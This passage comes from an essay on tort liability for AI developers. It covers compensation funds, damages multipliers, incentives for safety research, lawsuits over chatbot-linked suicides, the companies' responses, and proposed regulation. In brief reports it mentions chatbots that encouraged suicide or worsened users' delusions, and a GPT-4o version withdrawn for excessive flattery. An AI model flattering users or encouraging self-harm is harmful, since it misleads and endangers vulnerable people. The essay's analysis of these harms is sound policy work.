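Suppose a radiologist and an AI system both miss a tumour on a scan. If the fund covers only injuries caused by AI, the patient has to show that the radiologist would have found the tumour if the software had not marked the scan as clear. A second patient with the same injury and the same need for money, whose radiologist used no software, would have to prove malpractice in court or go without compensation.

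A fund limited to AI injuries would treat the two patients differently for no good reason, and the boundary will become harder to draw as more products and services contain AI. Engstrom found that disputes over which injuries a scheme covers had burdened other American no-fault systems too. A general accident scheme like New Zealand's would avoid many of these disputes, but persuading American legislators to replace most injury law would be much harder than setting up a fund for one industry.

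A narrow fund makes more sense when people can easily tell which harms it covers. Crashes involving automated vehicles and unauthorised purchases by AI agents meet that test. Harm from a chatbot's bad advice is hard to attribute to the chatbot, because the user may have heard the same advice from a friend or a website.

### Causation without a table of injuries

Vaccine doses are recorded, and decades of research connect some vaccines to particular reactions. There is no comparable research on chatbots and suicide, but a fund could still base a presumption on the conversation. For example, it could presume that a chatbot contributed to a death if the chatbot explicitly encouraged suicide and the user killed himself within a week. The 19-year-old's parents could use his messages to show that the presumption applies, without hiring a psychiatrist.

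A looser presumption that inferred causation from chatbot use alone would be expensive. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If half of them had used a chatbot, the fund could owe $250,000 for each of about 24,500 deaths, or more than $6 billion a year. Nearly all of that money would go to families whose loss had nothing to do with AI.

The difficult claims would fall between these two rules, such as when a chatbot responds warmly to a user's despair for months without ever mentioning suicide. The special masters' three-part test could apply to these claims. An expert would offer a theory of how such conversations do harm, the messages would show the sequence of events, and their dates would show the timing. In some cases this would be easier than proving causation in court, but the family would again need an expert, and the fund would have to pay for one on each side.

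### Who pays the levy, and who keeps the right to sue

Haykel warns that nobody has enough data on AI injuries to set the right contribution. Even the vaccine program, which covers a far more predictable product, misjudged the amount. According to GAO, its trust fund had grown to $1.3 billion by 1999, mainly because the vaccine tax brought in more than the program paid out in claims.

A flat levy would be the easiest to collect but would do little for safety. Suppose two developers of equal size cause 10 and 40 injuries a year, and the fund pays $250,000 for each injury. Under a flat levy, each developer contributes $6.25 million a year. The more dangerous developer could prevent 20 of its injuries by spending $3 million a year. That would save the fund $5 million, but the developer's own levy would fall by only $2.5 million, less than it spent. If each developer paid for the injuries it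 caused, the same spending would save the more dangerous developer $5 million, more than it spent.

Matching the levy to each developer's record would also reduce a problem Haykel identifies with voluntary funds, that the safest companies would leave to avoid subsidising the others. But a small developer may have too few claims to reveal much about its safety, and any developer's record with last year's model may not predict the safety of this year's. The fund could instead pay the victim first and then recover the money from the developer responsible, as the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund tries to do with polluters. The fund would then have to pay to prove that the developer was responsible, but it could afford the engineers needed and would use them in many cases.

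Legislators would also have to decide which lawsuits to allow. If people could sue only over gross carelessness, they would need internal emails and safety tests, the most expensive evidence, to get into court. A threshold based on the severity of the injury, as in no-fault car insurance, would be cheaper to apply. People with losses under, say, $250,000 would use the fund, while the 19-year-old's parents could still sue. The fund would help the people whom contingency lawyers now turn away, and the larger cases would continue to expose how developers make decisions. Developers would gain less from such a fund because they would still face the lawsuits they fear most, so they would probably oppose paying for it.

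## How the cost of suing changes developers' safety incentives

A lawsuit can make other people safer if the prospect of paying leads the developer to prevent further injuries. Suppose a safety measure would cost a developer $3 million and prevent $10 million of harm. Society would gain $7 million, but the developer weighs the cost only against what it would otherwise have to pay, which depends partly on the claim rate, the share of the harm that ends in compensation. At a claim rate of 20 percent, the measure saves the developer $2 million in damages, so the developer declines it unless it also saves more than $1 million in defence costs.

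Defence costs could well be large enough for the safety measure to pay for itself. If it prevents eight lawsuits that would each cost $200,000 to defend, it saves another $1.6 million. *Welfare Implications of Costly Litigation under Strict Liability* (Hylton, 2002) sets out conditions under which more expensive litigation makes companies take more precautions. But fewer victims sue when suing costs them more.

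A developer can also lower the claim rate. If its products cause $50 million of harm a year and the claim rate is 20 percent, it pays $10 million. An arbitration clause that cuts the rate to 10 percent saves $5 million a year and costs almost nothing to write. The clause also halves the damages that the safety measure would avoid, which makes the measure an even worse investment.

### Multiplying damages

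The traditional answer in economics is to divide damages by the claim rate. At a claim rate of 20 percent, this makes damages five times as high. The safety measure would then save the developer $10 million in damages instead of $2 million, so the developer would spend the $3 million it costs.

Hylton and Miceli (2005) point out in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* that dividing damages by the share of victims who sue overcorrects, because larger damages lead more victims to sue. If a law firm needs damages of $2.5 million to break even, a multiplier of 5 would let it take a case over a loss of $500,000. If the claim rate then rose from 20 to 60 percent, the developer would pay $3 for every dollar of harm and might spend up to $30 million to prevent $10 million of it. If doubling damages raised the claim rate to 50 percent, a multiplier of 2 would be exactly right, because the developer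 would pay $1 for every dollar of harm.

Hylton and Miceli estimate that damages across the American tort system as a whole should be multiplied by about 2. They compare RAND's figure for the cost of nonfatal accidents in the late 1980s, $175.9 billion, with the roughly $68 billion that victims received from lawsuits, insurers and employers' schemes. After adding victims' legal costs, the ratio is 2.7, and they choose a figure roughly midway between that and 1. The estimate is little more than an informed guess, and it includes many accidents that nobody was legally responsible for. They find no need to multiply malpractice damages, but they estimated patients' losses from insurers' records, which omit most of the people who never claim.

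Courts seldom multiply damages in this way. They normally award what the plaintiff lost, and a jury hearing one family's case cannot tell how many other victims never sued. Punitive damages could serve the same purpose, but a plaintiff usually has to prove malice or conscious disregard of a danger. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, even though those people's losses are the reason for multiplying damages.

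*Mathias v. Accor* (2003) is a rare exception. It involved a Chicago motel that had refused to pay $500 to have every room sprayed for bedbugs. The jury awarded each of two guests $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Judge Richard Posner upheld the award, reasoning that a company caught only half the time should pay twice as much when it is caught. Legislatures can set multipliers directly, as Congress did by tripling damages for antitrust violations.

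### What economists predict under negligence and strict liability

Hylton showed in 1990 that when lawsuits are costly, companies take too little care under both strict liability and negligence. In Hylton and Miceli's restatement of the model, only the company can prevent accidents, it either takes care or doesn't, and victims sue when the damages exceed their cost of suing. Under strict liability, the company ignores the losses of victims who don't sue and the legal costs of those who do. In the opening example, victims who never recover anything bear $8 million of the $10 million in losses, so the measure would have to save the company $8 million in defence costs to make up for those losses.

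A negligence rule has a different weakness in this model. The court asks whether a precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent, but ignores the legal costs it would also prevent. If an $11 million precaution would prevent the $10 million of harm and save the parties a combined $2 million in legal costs, it would be worthwhile, but a company that refused to take it would not be negligent.

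In *The Welfare Implications of Costly Litigation in the Theory of Liability*, Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1986) are more optimistic about negligence. They describe a company that can spend $100 to reduce a victim's loss from $700 to $500. Suing costs the victim $1,000, so she never sues and the company does nothing. If the court adds $301 to her damages, she will sue over a $700 loss, which now brings her $1,001, but not over a $500 loss, which brings her $801. The company therefore spends the $100, and she does not sue.

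In other examples, Polinsky and Rubinfeld find that damages should be lower than the loss, because the lawsuits cost more than the care they encourage is worth. Under negligence, adjusting damages appropriately always produces the right amount of care in their model without any lawsuits, because nobody sues a company that has met the standard. But this assumes that everyone knows what the standard requires and whether the company met it. They acknowledge that without that assumption people would sue, the cases would generally be more complicated than under strict liability, and neither rule would be clearly better. The assumption doesn't hold for chatbot developers now, since no appeal court has said what reasonable care requires of them.

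Negligence liability can also give a developer a stronger incentive to take care than the claim rate suggests, a point Hylton and Miceli take from the law professor Richard Craswell. Suppose a chatbot causes $40 million of harm without the $3 million safety measure and $30 million with it. A developer that skips the measure could be liable for the whole $40 million, while one that takes it would owe nothing.

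| Rule | Claim rate if the developer skips the measure | Damages the measure saves |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 20% | $2 million |
| Negligence, same claim rate | 20% | $8 million |
| Negligence, when carelessness is expensive to prove | 5% | $2 million |
| Negligence, when victims must show that the carelessness caused their injury | 20% | $2 million |

In the second row, the developer adopts the measure. In the last row, it pays only for the extra $10 million of harm, so the negligence rule loses its advantage. Courts that relax the requirement to prove causation, as some do when carelessness is clear, therefore strengthen the developer's safety incentive as well as help the plaintiff.

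Higher damages make both sides spend more on a case. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages*, estimate that the American tort system spends about a dollar on litigation for every dollar that reaches a victim. In their example, each side's legal costs are $2,500 plus 30 cents per dollar of damages, and the best award for a $10,000 loss is $5,459. They add that lowering damages does little to weaken incentives when a company faces strict safety regulation or strong market discipline. Most AI developers don't face such regulation, which weakens the case for cutting damages for the harm they cause.

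### Which harms developers have most reason to prevent

A developer saves the most by preventing the harms that lead to lawsuits. In this table, each measure costs $3 million, prevents $10 million of harm and saves no defence costs. The claim rates are only illustrative.

| Harm | Claim rate | Damages saved | Multiplier of one over the claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and grave injuries | 60% | $6 million | 1.7 |
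| Wrongly refused insurance claims | 20% | $2 million | 5 |
| Wrongly rejected job applicants | 5% | $500,000 | 20 |
| Losses of $2 each, spread over millions of people | 0% | Nothing | None would work |

The developer adopts only the first measure, although all four are equally valuable to society. It may also move staff from other problems to the problem the first measure addresses. If its engineers could prevent either $10 million of harm from deaths or $30 million from biased hiring software, preventing the deaths would save the developer $6 million and preventing the bias only $1.5 million.

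For the same reason, developers have less incentive to prevent harms that are hard to trace. Ramakrishnan considers a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights for anyone to download. If a criminal uses the downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model it was. They would have a better chance if the criminal had used the model on the developer's servers, which can keep logs. The developer therefore faces less liability for the riskier kind of release. A negligence rule partly corrects this, because a jury can find that releasing the weights was careless, but the victims still have to prove that the developer's model was involved.

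### Why liability can discourage safety research

Ramakrishnan worries more broadly that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating their own products. A careful test can help a developer show that it acted reasonably. But the results may also help plaintiffs prove that the product injures people and that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages.

Suppose a developer could spend $1 million to find out whether its chatbot worsens users' delusions. Suppose also that the chatbot does, and that it has already caused $25 million of harm and will cause another $25 million if it isn't fixed. If nobody studies the problem, plaintiffs struggle to prove causation and recover only 5 percent of the $50 million total, or $2.5 million. If the developer studies and fixes the problem, it prevents the second $25 million of harm, but plaintiffs use the study to recover 40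 percent of the first $25 million, or $10 million. Including the cost of the study, the developer ends up $8.5 million worse off than if it had not investigated.

Companies may try to keep damaging words out of their records. A 2008 General Motors staff presentation listed 69 words and phrases to avoid in written reports, including "defect" and "deathtrap". American regulators published the presentation in 2014, when they penalised the company for its slow recall of cars with a faulty ignition switch. Fear of regulators may have been as much of a motive as fear of lawsuits.

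There is less evidence that AI developers have reacted this way, and outsiders cannot count the studies that a developer decided not to run. In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued it, OpenAI published its estimate of how many ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI also said that a newer model gave far fewer bad responses, so the announcement may also have helped the company's defence.

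Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is worse in AI than in most industries because society depends on a few developers to discover what their models can do. Drug companies also have reasons not to look for side effects, but regulators make them run trials. Replacing negligence with strict liability would only partly help. Evidence of carelessness would matter less, though it could still increase an award, and evidence of causation would be even more damaging to the developer.

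Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that failed to investigate or disclose a harm, or that did not hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for not having hired evaluators. But a court could impose these penalties only after someone had won a lawsuit. In the delusions example, extra damages would have to raise the $2.5 million to more than $11 million before the study was worth running. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change to liability would be enough.

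### Publicity, reputation and sealed settlements

Lawsuits can also reveal a company's conduct to customers and investors, who can then react. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), the law professors Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that negligence reveals conduct better than strict liability does, because the plaintiff has to find out what the company knew.

In 2010, for example, Brooke Melton died in Georgia when her car crashed after a faulty General Motors switch cut its power. Her parents' engineer compared switches from different model years and found that the company had changed the design without changing the part number. Their lawyer questioned a General Motors engineer about this under oath in 2013, and the company began the recall in February 2014.

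The risk that a lawsuit will reveal its decision can make the safety measure worthwhile for the developer in the opening example. If skipping the $3 million measure creates a 30 percent chance that a lawsuit reveals the decision and costs the developer $5 million in business, the expected loss is $1.5 million. Adding the $2 million in damages brings the total to $3.5 million, which is more than the measure costs.

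Ramakrishnan quotes a claim that several studies have found reputation to be a stronger deterrent than damages. One of those studies, by Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott in 1993, was about fraud. But when they and Eric Wehrly studied environmental violations in 2005, they found that companies' market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties, which suggests little reputational loss. This is probably because customers punish a company that cheats them more readily than one that harms strangers, such as rejected job applicants.

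A confidential settlement, like Character.AI's with Garcia, removes much of this pressure. A developer that expects to lose $5 million in business if its emails become public can offer the family up to that much extra for silence, and the family has good reason to accept. In Florida, agreements that conceal a public hazard are unenforceable, but most states have no such general rule. A settlement is less effective at hiding conversations than emails, because families already have the transcripts and can quote them in a public complaint before settling.

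### Patient safety after damage caps

No good study has tested whether lawsuits make AI developers more careful, but researchers have tested whether they make doctors and hospitals more careful. When a state caps malpractice damages, doctors and hospitals have less to fear from lawsuits, so care should get worse if that fear was protecting patients.

Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) compared hospitals in five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals in other states. Preventable complications gradually became more common in the states with new caps, including complications that seldom lead to lawsuits, such as infections from intravenous lines. This suggests that hospitals had become less careful in general, although something else in those states could also have caused the increase.

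Most other evidence points the opposite way. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena (2016) used data from 1979 onwards in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* and found at most a modest effect from caps and similar reforms. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* and concluded that greater liability risk was mostly not associated with better care. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue. These patients received about 5 percent less care than patients who could sue, with no measurable difference in outcomes.

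The model would predict weak effects if claims are as rare as in the New York hospital records from 1984, because a cap then changes the payment in only a tiny share of cases. Doctors also rarely pay damages themselves, and their insurance premiums often depend little on their own record. A frontier developer that pays claims with its own money should respond more strongly. The malpractice studies are therefore a reason to doubt that lawsuits automatically improve safety, but they are much weaker evidence about a company facing dozens of death claims over one product.

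### What OpenAI and Character.AI changed after being sued

Both companies made their chatbots more restrictive for teenagers soon after families sued them.

| Date | Change | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces new safeguards for minors and a notice after an hour of use | Garcia files her suit the same day, with heavy press coverage |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families sue that week, and Texas's attorney general opens an investigation |
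| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines sued in August; a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing take place in September |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for users under 18 | More families sued in September; California passed SB 243 in October, and two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Many suits blame that model, but OpenAI says only 0.1 percent of users still choose it each day |

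The timing of the first change suggests that Garcia's suit prompted it, though Character.AI said it had been working on some of the safeguards for months. OpenAI announced its plans for parental controls on the day the Raines sued. The later changes are harder to attribute. When Character.AI announced the end of open-ended chats for minors, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators.

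Developers also make such changes without a lawsuit. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o within days, after users complained. It also added reminders to take breaks, three weeks before the Raines sued. In August 2025, Meta restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers after Reuters revealed that internal rules had allowed romantic conversations with children. Meta had not faced a comparable group of lawsuits over deaths linked to its chatbots.

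Lawsuits, publicity and legislation are connected causes, however. Reporters learned about several of the deaths from the complaints, and Garcia campaigned for SB 243. The suits probably sped up the changes, partly by creating pressure from the press and legislators. Nearly all the changes concern teenagers and self-harm, as the model predicts, but these subjects also attract the most press attention.

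### Could lawsuits make developers too cautious?

The opposite danger is that liability keeps useful products off the market. Suppose a medical chatbot is worth $50 million to society, earns its developer $8 million in profit and causes $10 million of harm. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would withdraw the chatbot, even though society is $40 million better off with it. If victims claim for only 20 percent of the harm, the developer pays $2 million and keeps selling it. But the same low claim rate would also keep a product on the market that had the same profit and harm but was worth only $9 million to society, which would leave society $1 million worse off.

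Liability can also influence which customers a developer serves. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer might prefer business customers to the public, because some consumers will have mental health problems, which makes lawsuits more likely. Character.AI's decision about teenagers can be seen as sensible caution or as taking away something many of them enjoyed. Courts hear only from people harmed by chatbots, because teenagers who lose access to a helpful one cannot sue over it.

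R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* makes the broader case against relying on lawsuits. The institute, which favours limited government, argues that nobody can predict how a court will divide blame among the companies that build, adapt and deploy a model. It says developers will therefore design defensively, and only large companies will be able to afford the lawyers. It prefers disclosure rules that become stricter as the risk grows, industry standards, and cheap ways to resolve common disputes. It also criticises the AI LEAD Act, the federal liability bill from 2025, for imposing duties so vague that developers would follow the strictest reading.

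Some of the institute's evidence is weak. It says that 70 to 80 cents of every tort dollar goes to lawyers and administration, but Tillinghast and the Chamber of Commerce estimate that victims receive about half. Its objection to vague duties applies just as much to ordinary negligence, which developers already face. The institute also says that many people injured by AI will never get to court. This is probably true, but discouraging lawsuits would make it worse unless the cheaper remedies came first. The institute does accept that developers should be liable when defective systems cause tangible injuries.

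Ball instead proposes letting developers volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government has authorised. In exchange, a developer that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models, though it could still be sued under civil rights and consumer protection laws. The bodies would compete with each other, with government oversight meant to stop them from competing by being lenient.

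Shielding developers of certified models from lawsuits over misuse could improve safety if the certification standard were demanding, since inspectors would examine risks that no plaintiff had yet discovered. But if a criminal used a certified model to defraud someone, the victim would lose any claim against the developer without having agreed to give it up, and the criminal probably couldn't pay. Lawyers would also dispute what counts as misuse, which OpenAI already raises as a defence in the Raine case.

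Studies of other industries suggest that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* cites evidence that low to moderate liability encourages research and development and that only very high liability reduces it. A plausible reason for the increase is that companies invest in safer designs. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* that inventors patented fewer new medical implants, though not fewer new plastics, after suppliers of plastics for implants suddenly faced much more liability. An AI developer that supplies models to thousands of small companies might respond like the plastics suppliers and refuse the riskiest customers.

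Liability could realistically make developers too cautious about services like medical advice, but it seems unlikely to make them too careful about harms for which almost nobody sues.

### Safety rules for harms that nobody sues over

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that regulation has the advantage when injured people are unlikely to sue or the company could not pay. A regulator can require a precaution before anyone gets hurt and does not need a victim with a large loss. In the opening example, the safety measure costs the developer $1 million more than it would save the developer. A $10 million fine for skipping the measure would make it worth adopting if the chance of being fined were above 10 percent.

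Regulation is weaker when the company knows much more than the regulator, as AI developers usually do. Officials can't require a precaution they have never heard of, and a badly chosen rule may impose costs on every developer without making anyone safer. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate their own risks, and to empower officials or independent experts to check that they do. This would also reduce the advantage of staying ignorant, because developers could no longer choose whether to test for risks.

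California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic risks, but they would do little for a rejected job applicant. Better rules for hiring software might require regular tests for bias and let officials inspect the results. Making the results public could also help applicants sue, because they would not have to pay an expert to run the tests.

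Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress as of December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The article mentions new liability only in the third proposal, the SAFE AI Act. This discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

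That provision might help a shopkeeper if someone else's AI agent damaged her systems, though she would still need a loss large enough to interest a lawyer. It probably would not help the 19-year-old's parents, because he was a user and not a third party. None of the three proposals is law, and neither is the AI LEAD Act, which would cover users' injuries.
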